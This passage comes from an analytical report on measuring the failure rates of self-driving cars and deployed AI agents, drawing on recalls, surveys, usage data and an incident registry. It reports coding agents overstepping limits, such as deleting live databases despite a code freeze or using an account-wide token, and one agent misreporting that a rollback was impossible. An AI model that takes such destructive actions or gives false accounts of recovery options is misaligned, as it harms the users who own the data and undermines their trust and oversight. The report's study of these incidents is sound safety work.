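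All 3,067 vehicles had the flaw. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and later traced the first known event to 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a corrected version on every car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. There were probably more events than citations, since Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Austin school district alone had documented 19 illegal passes.

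Waymo's crash rates don't reflect this fault, because nobody was hit. Failures per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a more useful measure than failures per mile, as with the valve that has to work only when the pressure rises, but the recall report doesn't give the number of encounters. Tens of millions of miles on earlier versions could not have revealed the flaw, because the old feature was harmless until another part of the software changed.

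Two recalls in 2026 followed the same pattern. One of them, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Of the 13 events in the report, five happened on 19 April in Phoenix and seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area. When all the cars make the same mistake, a single set of closed lanes can cause several events. An analyst who treated the 13 events as independent would be far too confident about the monthly rate. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, so it would not show the problem at all.

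The other recall followed a single event on 20 April, when an empty car detected a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the flaw affected 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. Waymo had no repair ready, so on the same day it stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. Narrowing the operating conditions is often the quickest fix for a learned system, and a fleet owner can apply it to every car at once.

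### What carries over to software agents

Pan and colleagues argue that the same models would work for agents if operators logged the agents' failures together with the exposure. The failures and the exposure have to cover the same use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides self-driving incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven in California alone and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles, which the paper warns is hard to compare with human crash rates. An agent's operator would make the same mistake by dividing failures reported by all customers by the tool calls of only those who share their logs.

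Severity classes also apply to agents. Of the 736 crashes involving automated vehicles that IIHS examined, only 22% were serious enough for a police report, so a raw count would have consisted mostly of minor crashes. But even an objective sign of severity can mislead. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, probably because fleets tow any car that can't resume driving by itself. Similarly, a rollback might indicate a serious agent error or just a cautious operator.

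Version tracking matters at least as much for agents as for cars. Waymo could trace the school-bus fault because it knew which software release each car was running and when that release had been installed. An agent's log would need to include the model version, prompt, tools, permissions and stored memory.

Other advantages of the driving record are harder to reproduce. A mile is a rough unit, but tool calls vary much more, from reading a file to deleting a database, so an operator would need separate failure rates for different kinds of action. Police forces and governments have also counted human drivers' crashes and miles for decades, which provides a baseline for comparison. Few companies know what share of invoices their own staff pay to the wrong supplier.

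A crash is also easy to notice. An agent's wrong payment may stay hidden until an audit, so an agent with few recorded errors may be reliable or may not have been checked. Waymo also owns every car and could restrict the whole fleet within a day of the flood. An agent's developer may have thousands of customers, each with different tools and permissions, so two copies of the same model may be different systems. Combining records from all the copies would give plenty of exposure, but the average failure rate might not be accurate for any of them.

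## Surveys and incident reports from deployed AI agents

The public evidence on the reliability of software agents consists of surveys of people who build them, usage data from one large developer, and accounts of individual accidents. Nobody publishes a failure rate for these agents like the failures per mile published for Waymo's cars.

### How closely people supervise deployed agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams with agents in service and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both carried out between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use.

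Sixty of these respondents reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of those, 68% said ten at most, and 47% said fewer than five. With 60 answers, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent investigates outages and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system.

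An unreliable agent is much more usable in short runs, because fewer errors build up and a person can catch many of them before they spread. But even with a complete record of failures in short, supervised runs, engineers could infer little about agents that run unsupervised for hundreds of steps.

Of the respondents with deployed agents, 38% ranked "core technical performance" as their top development priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The researchers conclude that reliability is the main obstacle. However, "core technical performance" also includes robustness and scalability, so fewer than 38% may put reliability itself first.

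The interviews support the conclusion better than the 38% figure does. Seven teams lacked adequate tests and relied on experts to review the agent's work, and five found that mistakes increased as tasks became more complex. One team kept old models running because new ones broke its agent's workflow. Another team's agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. That team learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients, so it would struggle to count its failures for publication.

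The researchers recruited respondents through a Berkeley conference and online course, an industry meetup and professional networks. Their main results exclude agents that developers abandoned before a pilot for failing too often. The survey is therefore good evidence of how developers cope with unreliable agents, but not of how often agents fail.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and had its model Claude classify them. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, but that figure is probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a person when none was involved. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending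 an email to a customer.

The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, not of tasks. If irreversible calls occurred at random and each task took 100 calls, 55% of tasks would include at least one. They probably cluster, because an agent that answers customers sends many emails, while one that edits code may send none. Anthropic can't calculate the actual share of tasks because it can't reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions.

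Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

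Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each action to watching and intervening when needed. That may work well for code, which a person can test before releasing it, but it is much less useful against a command that causes damage immediately.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, who had been experimenting with the agent for 12 days or less. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deletion happened during a code freeze and despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work, and Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

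The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change live data while developing the app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. If Lemkin had believed the agent about the rollback, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

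The second loss was at DataTalks.Club, run by Alexey Grigorev, whose course site held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. According to his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, on the evening of 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up another website with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers. Terraform keeps a state file listing what it has already built, and Grigorev had left that file on his old computer when he moved to a new laptop.

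1. Without the file, Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began building duplicates. Grigorev noticed and stopped it.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop.
3. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course site. Grigorev didn't notice.
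4. The agent proposed removing the duplicates with Terraform's "destroy" command, since Terraform had created them. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it proceed.
5. Terraform destroyed everything on the old list, including the live database, the network and the automatic backups.

Each step seemed sensible given what Grigorev knew, and Terraform worked as designed. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had also rejected the agent's advice to keep the two sites separate. Amazon Web Services found a backup that he couldn't see and restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

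Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control, has turned on two kinds of deletion protection, and stores the state file online. He runs every Terraform command himself. He restores a backup automatically each night and checks that it can be read. By the formula used for the hypothetical database agent, testing daily instead of monthly would cut the chance of finding the backup broken from 2% to 0.07%.

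The third case, in late April 2026, involved PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, blames the coding program Cursor, which was running Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company Railway. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the live database, wrongly assuming that the volume belonged to the test environment.

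Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent the deletion request directly to Railway's API. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. The request also made the backups appear to be gone.

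It took nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old, but Railway, which keeps disaster backups at another site, later recovered all the data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to backups, and it plans to make each token's scope clearer.

### Causes that case reports can reveal

In all three cases, an agent working on another task had permission to delete live data, and the deletion needed no separate approval. For DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the same command also removed the backups that the owner could see. This is a common-cause failure, like the one caused by the shared credential in the hypothetical fault tree. It suggests an operator should first check whether the agent's credentials can also reach the backups.

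All three owners initially had reason to think their data was gone, and all three got it back. Such recoveries may not be typical, since backups failed to restore everything in two other reported cases. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July, and that backups restored only part of the data. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. The backup system had also failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage.

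The causes of an accident can also be disputed. The Swedish broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor", not AI. Amazon took a similar position on an interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times had reported that Amazon's AI coding tool chose to delete and rebuild a customer-facing system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon replied that the interruption happened because a person had misconfigured access controls. It now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

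Both explanations can be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action that only a misconfigured permission allows. A fault tree would join these two events with an AND gate. A database that lists either a person or an AI as at fault will record only one of them, and which one probably depends on who fills in the report.

### Why the reports do not give a failure rate

The 2026 reports include the losses at DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and *The Challenge*, the one that Antipov describes, and a coding agent's deletion of 48,000 files, covered in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. These five reports are equally compatible with very different loss rates. If these were the only such losses of the year and agents had run 100 million tasks in which they could delete important data, the rate would be one loss in 20 million tasks. If agents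 had run only 10 million such tasks and one loss in 100 became public, the rate would be one in 20,000.

Published incident reports also can't show whether agents are more dangerous than people. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no counts of mistakes or of use for either group. No one can use these reports to calculate how often safeguards work, because blocked actions, such as deletions, are rarely made public.

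Developers hold some of the missing data. A later Anthropic study drew on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If all 235,000 did so, they would accumulate 4.7 million hours a week. Dividing the publicised Claude Code accidents by that figure would give a very low rate, but only because the count of accidents would be much less complete than the count of hours.

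### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to collect these reports. They searched 17 kinds of source, including news, court records, security advisories and existing incident databases, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record has a link and a supporting quotation. One person assigned or settled the labels. A second checked them all but could see the first person's choices, so there is no independent measure of how consistent the labels are.

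The registry separates real harm from demonstrations that harm was possible:

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by its finder | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Most records in the collection come from security research and have little to do with ordinary errors. Only 38 concern a generative AI agent that acted and failed without an attacker, and 34 of those caused real harm, including Replit's deletion. That is a small sample from almost five years, but it is enough to suggest what to test. The researchers also compared the registry with InjecAgent, a security benchmark of 1,054 cases. Every InjecAgent case involved an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete the wrong database by mistake.

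Among the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, 24% involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues stress that this figure describes the collection, not the risk of using an agent. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and excluding those records raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Autonomy may increase the risk of harm, but these records can't establish that, because the mix of record types differs between levels of autonomy. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants, 8% for agents that needed approval, 24% for partly autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Of the 25 records about agents that needed approval, 23 were vulnerability reports or demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm, whereas more than half of those about fully autonomous agents were attacks or failures in use.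 When the researchers gave each group in the full registry the same mix of record types, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collected and how they labelled it. They disclose this and provide the data so that others can check it. A larger limitation is that the sources seldom include the details an engineer needs. For 390 of the 487 records, they don't describe how the safeguards performed, and the agent's access to tools is recorded as "unknown" in all 487.

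### What a usable record would contain

Pan, Hong and Xie use incident reports only to classify causes and decline to calculate rates from them. They want registries to publish the number of systems in use, the task-hours or the tool calls alongside the failures. They also want each failure recorded with its severity and the agent's setup. The PocketOS loss shows how much of such a record is already public after a well-documented accident:

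| Field | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Failure | Agent deleted the live database while working in a test environment |
| Model and software | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor |
| Tool | Direct request to Railway's programming interface |
| Permissions | Token for the whole account |
| Severity | 30-hour outage, with all data later recovered |
| Correction | 48-hour delay before deletions take effect |
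| Exposure | Not published |

The number of tasks that similar agents carried out with the power to delete live data is missing, and no single company could easily supply it. Anthropic sees the tool calls its model makes but often can't tell which belong to the same task or whether they affect a live system. Railway sees deletions, but its interface treated the agent's request like one from any script. PocketOS knew which deletion was a mistake, but only for its own account.

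Two shared databases supply part of the record. The AI Incident Database groups public reports by incident, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor based on news stories. Both have entries on PocketOS that need checking. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces an article that dates the deletion to Friday 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered all the data. Severity is often unclear in the first few days, so incident databases have to update their entries.

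Even perfect incident reports would not include how much the agents were used, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA's long-running voluntary reporting system for aviation incidents can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

A developer could produce a first estimate without waiting for a complete registry. Suppose Anthropic had followed up its 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that none had permanently destroyed a user's data by mistake. If the sessions were independent and a random sample of use, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 133,000 sessions with 95% confidence. The developer would have to ask users as well as read the transcripts, because some users discover a loss only after the session ends.
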